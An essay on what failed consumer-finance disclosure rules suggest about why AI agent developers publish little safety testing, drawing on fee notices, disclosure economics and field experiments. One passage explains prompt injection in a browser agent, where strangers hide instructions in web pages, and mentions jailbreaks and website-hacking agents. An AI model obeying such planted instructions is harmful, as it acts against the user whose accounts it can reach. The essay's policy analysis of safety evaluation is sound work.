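# What failed disclosure rules in consumer finance can and cannot predict about how AI developers document agent safety

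## Fee notices, agent safety documents and the question that links them

Mandated disclosure is a legal duty to give another party, or the public, specified information. For example, lenders must state what a loan costs, and doctors must explain the risks of an operation before the patient consents. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011) described it as the most common way modern societies protect personal autonomy, and argued that it fails because people learn little from the disclosures and make no better decisions with them.

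Companies that sell AI agents, software that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, now face calls to publish how they tested their products and what protections they built in. Audits such as the AI Agent Index (2025) find that these companies publish far more about what agents can do than about how they made them safe. One possible explanation, drawn from decades of fee notices, is that developers don't write safety documents because nobody reads documents of that kind. Whether it holds depends on what exactly went wrong with fee notices and with safety documents.

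### A credit card offer

When a bank mails a household a credit card offer, the Truth in Lending Act, which the US Congress passed in 1968, requires it to print the price of the credit on or with the offer. According to the Act's statement of purpose (U.S. Code, *Title 15*), disclosure makes borrowers aware of what credit costs, awareness helps them compare lenders' terms, and informed borrowing strengthens competition among lenders. Congress amended the Act in 1988 to deal specifically with card offers. In 1989, the Federal Reserve Board issued a rule that put most of the required facts into a table it designed (copy held by the National Consumer Law Center; NCLC, 2019).

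The headline figure in the table is the annual percentage rate, or APR. A card issuer that charges 0.05% interest a day multiplies by 365 and states an APR of 18.25%. A card's APR is only the interest rate, as Cannon and Soucy point out in *Credit Card APR vs. Interest Rate*, and fees are listed in separate rows further down. For loans in general, the APR combines interest and fees in one yearly rate. For that reason, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that now writes these rules, presents it as an "apples-to-apples" measure in its public glossary, *Credit cards key terms*.

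The CFPB's *G-10(B) Applications and Solicitations Sample (Credit Cards)*, a filled-in example, shows what the household would see. Purchases carry an APR of 8.99% to 19.99%, depending on the applicant's creditworthiness. The APR is 15.99% on balances transferred from another card and 21.99% on cash advances. A late payment can trigger a penalty APR of 28.99%, which lasts until the customer makes six minimum payments in a row on time. There is no annual fee. Transferring a balance costs $5 or 3% of the amount, whichever is greater, up to $100.

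A reader who moves a $2,000 debt to this card and pays it off after a year would pay about $320 in interest, ignoring compounding, plus a $60 transfer fee. The total cost is about 19% of the debt, not 15.99%. The table lists both the interest rate and the fee, but the reader has to find the two rows and add them up, then do the same for a rival card.

Regulators have worked for decades to make credit card costs easier to understand. The Federal Reserve's *Truth in Lending* (2000) revised the table of costs so that consumers would better "notice and understand" them. Its *Truth in Lending* (2009), which followed consumer testing, made issuers highlight fees and the reasons a penalty rate might apply. The current rule, the CFPB's *§ 1026.60 Credit and charge card applications and solicitations*, requires at least 16-point type for the purchase rate and bars from the table anything the rule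 does not require or permit. For instance, an issuer with a variable rate must name the index behind it but may not add the index's current value. Issuers have little to devise themselves, and under the CFPB's *Appendix G to Part 1026*, a bank that properly uses the official model form has complied.

For the notice to do what Congress hoped, six things have to happen:

1. The firm writes the notice and delivers it with the offer.
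2. The customer reads it.
3. The customer understands it.
4. The customer compares the terms with those of other offers, or with not borrowing at all.
5. The customer acts on the comparison, by picking a cheaper card or avoiding a fee.
6. Firms see customers responding and compete on the disclosed term.

The last step could help even people who throw the table away. If enough other customers respond to the rate, the bank has a reason to lower it for everybody.

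The legal duty covers only step 1, so a bank can comply in full even if every later step fails. For an online offer, the bank may put the table behind a link, provided that the applicant cannot bypass it before submitting the form. The applicant does not have to scroll through the table, and under the CFPB's official commentary the bank "need not confirm that the consumer has read the disclosures".

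### Agents and the documents about their safety

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and acting on computers or websites with limited human input. An agent asked for a cheap flight can open the airlines' websites, fill in the forms and pay, while a chatbot would answer with text. Definitions vary, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) counted a product as an agent only if it passed four tests. The product had to make consequential decisions without constant input from the user, and pursue a broad goal by breaking it into parts, which in practice meant using tools at least three times without help. It also had to be able to change something in its surroundings, beyond holding a conversation, and handle loosely worded instructions across a range of tasks.

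Those same abilities let an agent do harm directly. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that hacks websites on its own. A chatbot, by contrast, usually does harm through a person who acts on its output, for example by running malicious code it wrote.

Every agent of this kind runs on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model. Developers build software around the model to handle planning, memory and the use of tools, which Casper and colleagues call scaffolding. The agent developer is the company that offers the finished product, whether or not it built the underlying model. OpenAI makes both the model and the scaffolding for ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot, a business software company, sells agents under the name Breeze, which ran on OpenAI's models when Staufer and colleagues examined them. HubSpot's customers then configure those agents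 for their own purposes. The model's developer, HubSpot and the customer therefore all shape what a Breeze agent does, but none of them sees the whole of it.

Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, shows why the difference between product and model matters. The agent reads pages written by strangers, who can hide instructions that it may carry out as if they came from the user. This attack is called prompt injection. The damage depends partly on the model, but also on which accounts the developer has let the agent reach and what the agent may do without asking first. Readers can't judge the possible damage from a document about the model alone, and Staufer and colleagues warn that such a document may give buyers and regulators false assurance.

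A safety evaluation tests whether a system causes harm or lets somebody else make it cause harm. For a browser agent, testers might plant hostile instructions on a hundred web pages and count how often the agent obeys. Casper and colleagues' template for describing agents gives an idea of what a proper report contains. It has a field for whether the developer ran safety evaluations and what the results were. For outside testing, it has fields for who the testers were, what access they had, what they did and what they concluded.

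Such results belong in a system card, a document that a developer publishes with a model or agent to report its capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent covers topics including invented facts, fairness, hacking ability and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. It also covers how the agent could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

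A safety framework is a broader document that sets out a developer's standing policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are well-known examples. A company can have a framework and still publish no evaluation of the agent it sells. Makers of business software often cite certificates such as SOC 2 instead, which cover the security of customers' data but not how the agent behaves.

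These documents have no equivalent of the APR. If one developer reports that its agent obeyed 4% of hostile instructions and another reports 9%, comparing the figures is of little use unless both developers ran the same attacks on agents with similar tools and permissions. A more basic difference is that a bank already knows its interest rate when it writes the notice, while a developer has to spend money and staff time on a test before it has anything to report.

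### Failures at different steps

Consumer finance companies wrote their notices because the law required it, and critics' complaints concern what customers did next (steps 2 to 5). With agents, the process often fails at step 1, writing the document. Staufer and colleagues, whose snapshot is dated December 31, 2025, describe the reporting they looked for as voluntary, although laws such as California's SB 53 have begun to require some safety disclosure.

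Fee notices are required by law, which limits what the finance record can show about documents that developers choose to write. A card issuer must print the fee table whether or not customers read it, but a developer with a free choice may well consider whether anyone will read what it writes. Studies of compulsory notices can therefore show a good deal about readers, but very little about what the same firms would have written voluntarily.

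A developer might advertise its browser agent's score on a test of everyday web tasks and publish nothing about hostile instructions. One possible explanation is reader limits, meaning that customers would not notice, understand or reward a safety report, so the developer does not bother to write one. Another is publisher incentives, where the developer has results but expects publication to bring lawsuits, costs or bad headlines, perhaps because somebody would read the report closely. The explanation may also be missing tests, where the developer never ran the evaluation and has nothing to publish.

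The explanations can overlap. A developer may skip a test because no customer has asked for one, or because a bad result in its files would be awkward in court. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart. Staufer and colleagues write "None found" where they could find no public information and reserve "None" for confirmed absence. That caution is right, but it doesn't show why a developer published nothing, and the remedy depends on the reason. Clearer and shorter documents might help if the obstacle lies with readers, but not if the developer fears being sued or has no results to publish.

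### What "predict" could mean

The boldest version is that inattentive readers caused both failures. On this view, borrowers ignored the fee table, and agent developers have no reason to produce safety reports because buyers are indifferent to them. This is true only if readers' limits explain much of why developers don't publish such reports now. If the main reason is that developers fear liability or ran no tests, the claim fails, however solid the finance studies are.

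We can drop the claim about causes and still make a forecast. Suppose a law required agent developers to publish their safety evaluations. On this view, the documents would appear but little else would change, since customers would choose the same agents and developers would keep building them in the same way. This forecast depends on whether a safety document shares the features that made the fee table weak, and hardly at all on why developers are silent today. There are at least two reasons to doubt the resemblance. A duty to report a test can force a developer to run it, and the developer may then fix what it finds before any customer reads the results. The readers may also differ. Casper and colleagues intended their index for auditors and policymakers as well as ordinary users, and a professional auditor can use a technical document that most customers would skip.

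The remaining sense of "predict" concerns the form of the documents. The argument is that developers under a legal duty would write long, general documents with little detail specific to the product. Anyone can check this by reading what they publish. The form is a separate matter from whether the documents change behaviour, since a specialist might learn a lot from two hundred pages and a clear single page might go unread. The card offer is an awkward precedent for this forecast because its table is short and specific. Regulators made it so by fixing the rows, their order and the type size, and by excluding everything else. A law that required "a description of safety testing" and left the rest to the developer would not set those limits, so the card offer does not show what documents it would produce.

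## Theories of why readers ignore disclosures and why firms stay silent

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in a draft of *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, argue that a notice works only if lawmakers, firms and customers all get a long series of things right, which they rarely do. Their account is mostly about readers. Economists have a separate theory about firms that can choose whether to publish, and agent developers have mostly been in that position.

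### The case against mandated disclosure

The problem starts with legislatures, which face pressure to act after a scandal and find a disclosure law the easiest response. Such a law costs the government almost nothing and doesn't restrict prices or products. It also appeals to people who trust markets and to people who want consumers to decide for themselves. The US Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act by 92 votes to none. Firms rarely resist disclosure laws strongly, because they prefer them to stricter rules. When a notice fails, lawmakers tend to conclude that it left something out, so they add to it. The subprime mortgage crisis happened despite a long list of required mortgage notices, and reformers responded by proposing better notices.

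Firms then have to turn the law into a document, and if the law is vague, a firm that worries about enforcement will include everything it can think of. Firms that would rather not disclose can often comply without telling customers much. When American health plans had to reveal how they paid doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might distort doctors' decisions, and many presented them as rewards for better care. One unit of the University of Michigan's hospital used a single consent statement for all its procedures and gave it to patients just before each one.

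Of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's examples, the Clery Act is the closest to safety testing. It requires about 6,600 American colleges to publish crime statistics. The counting rules are so confusing that one expert who audits colleges said she had never found a campus in full compliance. The reports give total crimes rather than rates, so large colleges look worse than small ones. A college that polices its campus well and encourages students to report crimes also has more to publish, so it looks more dangerous than a careless one. Similarly, an agent developer that attacked its own product a thousand times and published every failure could look less safe than a rival that tried ten attacks and found nothing.

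Customers can misunderstand even a carefully prepared document. Many mortgage borrowers think the "discount fee" on their estimate is a discount, when it is a fee they will pay. Extra facts may not help even people who understand them. The psychologist Paul Slovic asked expert handicappers to predict horse races. They grew more confident as he gave them more information, but predicted no better with 40 facts than with 5.

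Ben-Shahar and Schneider think the decisive obstacle is what they call the accumulation problem: people receive too many notices to read them all, even if every one were excellent. In their article, an imaginary man named Chris reads every notice he meets in a day, from the sticker on his toaster's cord to the rules of his daughter's soccer league, and so has no time for his newspaper and misses half the football game. Ben-Shahar (2014) gives a real example in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of the book he and Schneider developed from the article. The CFPB used experiments to design a much better mortgage form, but it is only one of at least 50 forms a borrower receives at closing, and no single agency has the power to reduce the total.

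### Comprehension, overload and salience

A comprehension problem means readers can't understand a disclosure well enough to use it. The remedy is plainer wording or a figure that readers don't have to calculate themselves. For instance, a developer could replace "indirect injection success rate: 0.04" with "hostile web pages took control of the agent in 4 of 100 attempts".

Overload occurs when firms disclose more information than readers can take in. Writing more clearly won't solve this if the document is still two hundred pages long. Somebody has to cut or summarise it, and must decide what readers can do without.

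A disclosure has a salience problem when it is available but doesn't catch the reader's attention at the moment of decision. A short, clear page about hostile instructions may have no effect if it is on the developer's website while the user is giving the agent access to an email account. The remedy is to put the warning on the screen where the user grants access.

These remedies can conflict. Plain language usually makes a document longer, because technical terms say a lot in a few words. One attempt to simplify the Miranda warning, which American police give to suspects before questioning, put several of its parts into a single 32-word sentence. Making one item prominent may also distract from the others. In a survey about consent forms for medical research, some people wanted to highlight the researchers' financial interests, which raised the concern that patients would think these mattered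 more than everything else on the form.

Improving a single document cannot solve the problem of accumulation, because the burden comes from all the other disclosures a reader receives. The problem is probably less serious for a company that chooses an AI agent once a year than for a person who clicks through new terms every day.

### What the critics dispute

Critics object that Ben-Shahar and Schneider generalise too much from fine print, though few defend the fine print itself. In The Regulatory Review's *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (2015), a series of essays on their book, Charles Howland argues that many of the book's criticisms fall short for environmental, health and safety disclosures, except product warnings. Eric Orts, also in The Regulatory Review, objects to the book's use of Apple's very long iTunes terms as an example. Apple's lawyers wrote much of that text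 to protect the company, and no disclosure law required it.

Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, agrees with roughly 85% of their article but says they never define failure. They cite a finding that 90% of consumers don't understand how the APR relates to a simple interest rate. The disclosure may still have helped the other 10%, and whether that is enough depends on its cost and its other effects. A disclosure can also do harm. Cornelia Pechmann, a marketing researcher, tested a UPS advertisement that truthfully claimed a lower price than FedEx for delivery by 10:30 a.m. Of the people who saw it, 37% wrongly concluded that UPS was also cheaper for delivery by 5 p.m. A disclaimer cut that share to 29%, but it also cut the share who correctly understood the 10:30 price from 47% to 33%.

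Craswell's main contribution is to separate disclosure's static goal, helping people choose among the products already on sale, from its dynamic goal, giving firms a reason to improve those products. Let *s* be a product's true safety and *r* the safety customers believe it has. A disclosure serves the static goal by bringing *r* closer to *s*. For the dynamic goal, *r* should change about as much as *s* does, so ∂r/∂s should be close to 1. If a developer makes its agent 20 points safer and customers notice only 5 points of that improvement, the developer gets a quarter of the reward it should.

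Customers can therefore be wrong about how safe products are and still reward the firm that improves. Most car buyers couldn't explain how the government measures miles per gallon, but they can see which car has the higher figure. Conversely, a warning label on every salty food might correct people's beliefs about the dangers of salt but make them less alert to differences between brands.

Cigarettes provide some of Craswell's best evidence. In the 1950s and 1960s, information about the tar and nicotine in each American brand was public in some years and unavailable in others. Average levels typically fell while it was available and stopped falling when it wasn't. Steadily growing concern about smoking can't easily explain that pattern. Makers of low-tar brands also advertised their figures voluntarily, but no company volunteered to advertise the Surgeon General's warning, which was identical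 for every brand.

Craswell's argument still depends on some customers noticing. The economist Ginger Zhe Jin, in The Regulatory Review, describes firms that changed without customers noticing. When US water utilities had to disclose contaminants, large ones reduced their violations by 30 to 44%, although households can do little to switch their water supply. After Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, published ratings of dialysis centres, death rates fell at the badly rated ones, but the ratings had no effect on overall patient numbers. The dialysis result is weaker evidence, since a centre with an unusually bad year will often do better the next year anyway. Jin also cites a disclosure law on SUV rollover risk, which led carmakers to measure the risk, improve the measurements and adopt standards to reduce it.

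Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in *Disclosure*, call such effects on the firm the "telltale heart effect" and think they often explain why a disclosure law helps. They add that the effect on disclosers can also be harmful, since a doctor who has admitted to a conflict of interest, for example, may feel freer to act on it.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also doubt that a few careful readers protect everyone else. Careful readers may get a better deal only for themselves, for example by opting out of a clause that forces disputes into arbitration, while the clause still binds everyone who didn't read it. Consumer watchdogs often rely on their own tests rather than firms' notices. However, *Disclosure as Distribution*, an essay from the same symposium as Craswell's, notes that Ben-Shahar and Schneider make an exception for settings such as securities markets, where sophisticated readers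 do help naive ones. Buyers of agents include both individuals and large companies, so it matters a good deal whether careful buyers would help the others or only themselves.

### Unravelling

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, firms will reveal the quality of their products even if no law requires it.

Suppose that agents' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that each developer knows its own score. Buyers pay each developer an amount equal to the score they believe its agent has. If nobody publishes a score, buyers assume the average, 50, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing. Once they have, buyers can work out that the silent developers average 25, so everyone above 25 publishes too. The average among the silent drops to 12.5, and this process, called unravelling, continues until only the worst developer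 has no reason to publish.

Developers will all publish their scores voluntarily only if publishing is free, buyers can check the scores, and every developer has one. Buyers also have to know that developers have scores and treat silence as bad news.

Restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, didn't behave this way. A 2011 policy let them choose whether to post their hygiene grades online. Jin reports that only 57.6% of inspections led to a posted grade, and 48% of the restaurants that didn't post had earned an A. Posting may have seemed unnecessary because the full inspection reports were already online. Still, a diner who took a missing grade as a sign of a dirty kitchen would often have been wrong. Laboratory experiments also find less unravelling than the theory predicts.

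### When publishing has a cost

In 1983, the accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia added a cost of publication. A firm with moderately good news may stay silent because the gain from publishing is smaller than the cost, and outsiders can't tell whether it is hiding moderate or terrible news. For an agent developer, publishing could show attackers which hostile instructions work, take up staff time and lead to lawsuits.

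The example above can include both this cost and inattentive buyers. Publishing costs *c*, in the same units as the buyers' payments. A share *n* of buyers are naive and assume that a silent developer scores 50. The rest correctly work out the average score of the silent developers. All buyers believe a published score.

Let *t* be the score at which a developer is indifferent between publishing and silence. If it publishes, it earns t − c. If it stays silent, naive buyers pay 50. Sceptical buyers pay t/2, because the silent developers' scores are spread evenly between 0 and *t*. The two choices are equally good when

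t − c = 50n + (1 − n)t/2

Moving the terms in *t* to the left gives t(1 + n)/2 = c + 50n, and so

t = 2(c + 50n)/(1 + n)

Developers below this cutoff stay silent. If publishing costs 50 or more, nobody gains by doing it.

| Cost of publishing (c) | Share of naive buyers (n) | Developers stay silent below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.5 | about 47 |
| 23.3 | 0 | about 47 |
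| 30 | 0 | 60 |

Two of these markets have a cutoff of about 47, even though half the buyers in the first are naive and every buyer in the second interprets silence correctly. Publishing is cheap in the first market and costs more than twice as much in the second. An auditor who counted safety documents would find the same developers silent in both. A shortage of safety documents is therefore not enough to show that inattentive readers caused it.

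The naive buyers here misjudge silence, but they read and believe a published score, which makes them more attentive than the customers Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe. Suppose a share *n* of buyers ignore safety documents and pay 50 whatever the developer does. Publishing then earns a reward only from the remaining buyers, and the cutoff becomes 2c/(1 − n). With a cost of 10, the cutoff is 40 if half the buyers ignore the documents. If four-fifths do, it is 100, and even a perfectly safe developer stays silent. If publishing is free, the cutoff is zero as long as anyone reads the documents. Buyers who ignore documents therefore cause silence only when publishing has a cost, because they make even a small cost hard to recover.

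Missing tests have a different effect, which another accounting theorist, Ronald Dye, analysed in 1985. Suppose publishing is free and all buyers are sceptical, but a random half of developers never tested their agents and can't prove that they didn't. Buyers then judge silence less harshly, because a silent developer may be an average one with no results. This lets developers with bad results stay silent and pass as untested. The cutoff t is the score that equals what buyers would pay a silent developer. In this case t² + 200t = 10,000, so t is about 41. Roughly 71% of all developers then publish nothing: the half that never tested and about two-fifths of those that did.

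### Shrouded fees

In these examples, safer developers gain by showing buyers that they are safer. Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson showed in 2006 that competition doesn't always reward firms for disclosing when firms hide, or "shroud", part of a price.

Suppose a credit card costs a bank $50 a year per customer. The bank charges no annual fee, but half its customers each pay $100 a year in late fees that they didn't think about when they signed up, so it breaks even. A rival could offer a card with a $50 annual fee and no late fees, and run advertisements about the first bank's late fees. But a customer who learns about those fees can save $50 by taking the free card and setting up automatic payments. The rival's advertisements would send customers to the first bank, so neither bank has much reason to talk about late fees. Congress eventually limited these fees in its credit card reforms.

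The argument depends on informed customers being able to avoid the fee easily. Users of agents could do something similar. A person who learns that a free browser agent often follows instructions on hostile web pages might keep using it but never give it access to a bank account. A safer, more expensive rival then gains little by publicising the danger. If the agent is useful only with access to the account, the same person has a reason to switch, and the rival has a reason to publish its results.

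### Predictions that separate the explanations

The two markets with a cutoff of 47 look the same but would respond differently to a change of buyers. In the first, replacing the naive half of buyers with professionals who understood what silence meant would lower the cutoff from 47 to 20. In the second, every buyer was already sceptical, so the cutoff wouldn't move. Other changes can also distinguish between the explanations, and the table shows what to expect if each explanation worked alone.

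| Circumstance | Reader limits | Publisher incentives | Missing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers are professionals | Developers publish more | Little more appears in public | Little change, unless buyers insist on tests |
| Liability is high | Little change | Fewer test results, more general warnings | No direct effect on publication |
| The developer ran no tests | Developers that did test are often silent too | Developers that did test are often silent too, especially about bad results | Silence is mostly confined to these developers |
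| A legal duty begins | Existing results appear, but customers ignore them | Existing results appear in guarded language | Developers start testing, and results arrive later |

There is some reason to expect professional buyers to influence what developers disclose, but this is hard to test by counting public documents. Loewenstein and colleagues cite research suggesting that a US rule on hazardous chemicals at work has more effect where a union can interpret the complex information for employees. But a large company can request a developer's test results under a confidentiality agreement, in which case the public would see no new document. Researchers would therefore have to ask corporate buyers what they received as well as count what is on developers' websites.

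Liability can lead firms to write more warnings. Lauren Willis, in The Regulatory Review, complains that the law lets firms use warnings to escape responsibility for defective products. A developer that fears lawsuits therefore has good reason to warn users that its agent may make mistakes but withhold the error rate. Counting warnings and error rates together as safety statements would hide this pattern.

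Even a clear link between liability and silence wouldn't rule out inattentive readers, because higher publishing costs can increase silence whether or not some buyers are naive. In the worked example, adding 10 to the cost of publishing raises the cutoff from 47 to 67 when every buyer is sceptical, and from 47 to 60 when half are naive.

Outsiders usually can't see whether a developer ran tests, though court records, regulators' inquiries and former employees may reveal it in particular cases. If a developer turns out to have run none, the reason still matters, since it may have skipped them because it feared liability or because its customers didn't care.

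A new legal duty to report may provide the best evidence of why developers stayed silent, because it forces them to produce documents that outsiders can examine, including the dates of their tests. If a developer's first report describes tests from two years before the law, it had results and chose not to publish them. If all its tests began after the law passed, it is more likely that the developer had no earlier tests to report and that the law prompted the testing, as the rollover rule did for SUVs.

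A developer may have left old results unpublished because it assumed readers weren't interested or because it feared the consequences, and the way it presents them once it has to publish may help to tell which. A company that assumed nobody was interested has no reason to obscure a failure rate. A company that feared the consequences might leave out the number of attempts, describe the result only as "low", or ask the regulator to keep it confidential. The length of a disclosure is a poor guide, because managers in the model of company reporting in *Strategic complexity in disclosure* may use complexity either to give more precise information or to make a report harder for investors to understand.

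## Experiments on whether borrowers and savers use disclosures

Researchers can test directly whether people use a notice by randomly assigning them either the usual notice or a different one and comparing the results. Random assignment should make the two groups otherwise much alike, so a large difference in results very probably comes from the notice.

People who get a better notice may understand more, choose differently or end up with more money, but summaries of this research often don't distinguish between these outcomes. For example, a saver might learn that her bank pays more on another account but leave her money where it is. A credit card customer might set up larger monthly payments and still owe just as much a year later.

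### Clearer forms

In 2005, an American taking out a mortgage received two main cost documents, a Truth in Lending statement and a "Good Faith Estimate" of the charges due when the loan closes. In *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, a staff report for the US Federal Trade Commission, Lacko and Pappalardo (2007) tested how well borrowers understood these documents. They gave 819 recent mortgage borrowers the papers for two invented loans and asked up to 25 questions about the costs. Half the participants got the standard forms, and the other half got a three-page prototype designed without regard to the legal forms. Its first page summarized the key costs, and it left out what the researchers thought confusing or less important.

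Participants answered 61% of the questions correctly with the standard forms and 80% with the prototype. The gain varied widely from item to item.

| What participants had to identify | Wrong with standard forms | Wrong with prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Total up-front charges | 87% | 22% |
| Charges for optional credit insurance | 74% | 30% |
| A penalty for refinancing after two years | 68% | 44% |
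| Loan amount | 51% | 13% |
| Which of two loans cost less | 37% | 24% |
| A large final ("balloon") payment | 30% | 30% |
| APR | 20% | 5% |

Some of the biggest gains came on facts that the standard forms omitted or left vague. The law didn't require lenders to add up the up-front charges, and the standard wording was only that a borrower who repaid early "may" owe a penalty. The prototype showed the total, whether a penalty applied, and how large the penalty was. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from supplying missing facts rather than from plainer language. Emphasis alone didn't always help. Participants missed the balloon payment just as often when Lacko and Pappalardo highlighted it on their form.

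The redesign helped most with complicated loans, raising the share of correct answers from 56% to 78%, compared with a rise from 66% to 82% for simple loans. Poor credit had little to do with the confusion. With the standard forms, customers of mainstream lenders got 62.0% of the questions right, and customers of subprime lenders, which serve people with weaker credit, got 59.6%.

When asked which of two loans cost less, the question closest to a real decision, about a quarter of participants chose the wrong one even with the prototype form for both loans in front of them. They also had good reason to look at the forms, because they were being asked about the contents. Lacko and Pappalardo separately interviewed 36 recent borrowers about their own mortgages and found that some had relied on a loan officer's explanation instead of checking the documents. A few seemed to first learn of important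 loan terms during the interview. The experiment shows that a better form can greatly improve understanding among people who study it, but not whether they would then take a cheaper mortgage.

### Shorter documents

A mutual fund pools investors' money to buy shares or bonds, and its prospectus, the legal document describing the fund, sometimes runs to hundreds of pages. In 2007, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed letting funds send investors a summary of two to four pages instead. *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2011) tested the idea on 186 office staff at Harvard. Each person divided an imaginary $100,000 among four stock funds and another $100,000 among four bond funds. The researchers paid participants according to how one of their two portfolios later performed, about $100 on average. A third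 of the participants received only the full prospectuses, a third received only the summaries, and the rest received the summaries and could ask for the full versions, though very few did.

The summaries cut the average time spent on the two decisions from 31.2 minutes to 22.5. They had no detectable effect on the fees people paid, the past returns of the funds they picked or their confidence in their choices. The sample was small, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. For bond funds held for a year, a saving of about half a percentage point is within the margin of error. But in the other three comparisons, people with summaries chose slightly more expensive funds, so there is little sign of a missed benefit.

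Beshears and colleagues also tested whether people understood sales charges, which funds deduct once, when an investor buys or sells. Such a charge is much harder to justify on an investment that lasts a month than on one that lasts a year. Half the participants knew they were investing for only a month, yet they chose funds with average charges of 3%, about two percentage points more than necessary. To make up for the extra charge, their funds would have had to outperform the cheapest ones at a rate of roughly 24 percentage points a year. People made this mistake with both the short document and the long one.

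An earlier experiment by three of the same researchers had an even simpler right answer. S&P 500 index funds all track the same list of large American companies, so they earn almost the same return before fees. Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2010), in *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?*, asked 730 people to divide $10,000 among four of these funds, with payment again tied to later returns. The researchers handled the investments themselves, so participants couldn't get better customer service by paying higher fees. The best choice was to put all the money in the cheapest fund.

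Almost nobody chose the cheapest funds. Harvard staff who had only the prospectuses chose funds that cost an average of $456, when the cheapest cost $255. Choosing at random would have cost them $431. Business students at Wharton paid an average of $421 and a group made up mostly of Harvard college students paid $431, when both groups could have paid as little as $309.

Some participants also received a one-page list of each fund's fees and their cost in dollars. The page reduced average fees by $24 for the staff, $55 for the business students and $21 for the college students, although the last result could be due to chance. These reductions eliminated about an eighth of the staff's overpayment, half of the business students' and a sixth of the college students'. The share who put all their money in the cheapest fund rose from 3% to 9% among staff and from 6% to 19% among business students.

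The fee page improved people's choices somewhat, even though it added to the four prospectuses they were given. The SEC's summary gave people far less to read but didn't improve their choices. The two experiments used different funds and participants, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that length was not the main obstacle. The fee page singled out fees, whereas a summary that also covers strategy, risks, past returns and managers leaves readers to work out which fact matters.

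Another group received a page of each fund's long-run past returns, copied accurately from the prospectuses and with the usual warning that past performance doesn't guarantee future results. The figures covered different periods, so they were useless for comparing the funds. College students who saw them paid $55 more in fees than those who had only the prospectuses. The writer of a notice can therefore steer readers towards a worse choice by featuring the wrong figure, even if everything in the notice is true.

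### Notices about the cost of borrowing

Several large trials have tested how to draw people's attention to notices outside the laboratory, where, unlike experiment participants with little to do but read, they have other things to attend to.

Payday loans are small loans due on the borrower's next payday. At the time of *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing* (Bertrand and Morse, 2009), a typical customer borrowed about $350 and paid a fee of $15 to $17 per $100. That is an annual percentage rate (APR) of more than 400%, but many customers renew the loan repeatedly and think of each fee separately. In a phone survey of 185 borrowers, about half said they didn't know the APR on a typical payday loan. Many of the others answered about 15%, apparently mistaking the fee per $100 for a yearly rate.

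A national chain of payday lenders let Bertrand and Morse redesign the envelopes in which it handed over the cash. On some days, a store's customers got the usual envelope. On others they got one of three new designs:

- an APR comparison, with 443% for a payday loan beside 16% for a credit card and 18% for a car loan;
- a dollar comparison, in which a $300 payday loan cost $45 in fees after two weeks and $270 after three months, while a credit card cost $2.50 and $15;
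- a picture of how many times people typically renew a loan before they repay it.

The customer had already taken out that day's loan, so the envelope could only influence later borrowing. Bertrand and Morse used the lender's records to follow 1,441 customers of 77 stores for about four months. Customers with the ordinary envelope borrowed in 54% of the following pay periods. The dollar comparison reduced this share by 5.9 percentage points, or 11%. The effect seemed to take at least one pay period to reach its full size, perhaps because people needed time to find the money to repay.

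Customers could already see the fee on the store's wall and the APR in their paperwork. The dollar envelope mostly just multiplied that familiar fee by the number of times a customer might pay it. The APR envelope reduced borrowing by about 3.5 points in the main analysis, too little to rule out chance, and by 5.1 points in an analysis that used a shorter run of earlier records. The margin of error for the dollar envelope is wide, running from about 1 point to 10. Bertrand and Morse could not show statistically that the three designs differed, so the trial does not clearly support the conclusion readers often draw, that dollars work and percentages don't.

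Only about a fifth of customers agreed to take part, and those who did had lower incomes on average than those who refused. Some may have gone to other lenders, whose records Bertrand and Morse couldn't see. They checked areas with few or no rival stores and found that the dollar envelope had a similar effect there, but one of these checks involved only 66 people.

A much larger trial in Mexico gives less reason for optimism. *Are Information Disclosures Effective?* (Seira, Elizondo and Laguna-Müggenburg, 2017) reports on a trial run with a bank and the national banking regulator, using a sample of 167,190 credit cards drawn from the riskiest third of the bank's customers. The cardholders paid about 44% interest a year, and their card debt averaged roughly two months' income. Only 3% of those surveyed claimed to know their exact interest rate. The bank sent a random subset of the cardholders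 one of seven messages, alone in an envelope that looked like a monthly statement. A review on Jotwell, a website that covers legal scholarship, described the trial as a test of "smart" disclosure, the short and timely kind that regulators increasingly prefer to comprehensive documents.

The message with the customer's own interest rate had no effect on debt, late payment or the closing of accounts, and the sample was large enough to rule out all but very small effects. Ignorance of the rate can't have been the only problem, since the customers who most needed the figure didn't act on it. Similarly, Seira and two other economists had earlier found that Mexicans with several cards didn't shift their debt in response to differences in the cards' rates.

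A message about how many months the debt would take to repay slightly increased late payment. A warning against overconfidence about paying off debt reduced it by about 0.7%. The largest effects came from pictures that compared a customer's risk with that of similar clients. Late payment fell by 8.2% among customers told they were high-risk and rose by 7.6% among those told they were low-risk. About 11% of accounts were overdue in a typical month, so each change was slightly less than one percentage point. Any effects faded within a month or two.

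Being told that risk was low apparently made some customers less careful, and a reassuring safety score might similarly lead users to supervise an AI agent less.

### Placement, timing and effort

People who ignore a notice about debt may have good reasons. A payday borrower might need the cash to repair the car she drives to work, whatever the loan costs. Bertrand and Morse therefore take no position on whether the customers who kept borrowing were making a mistake.

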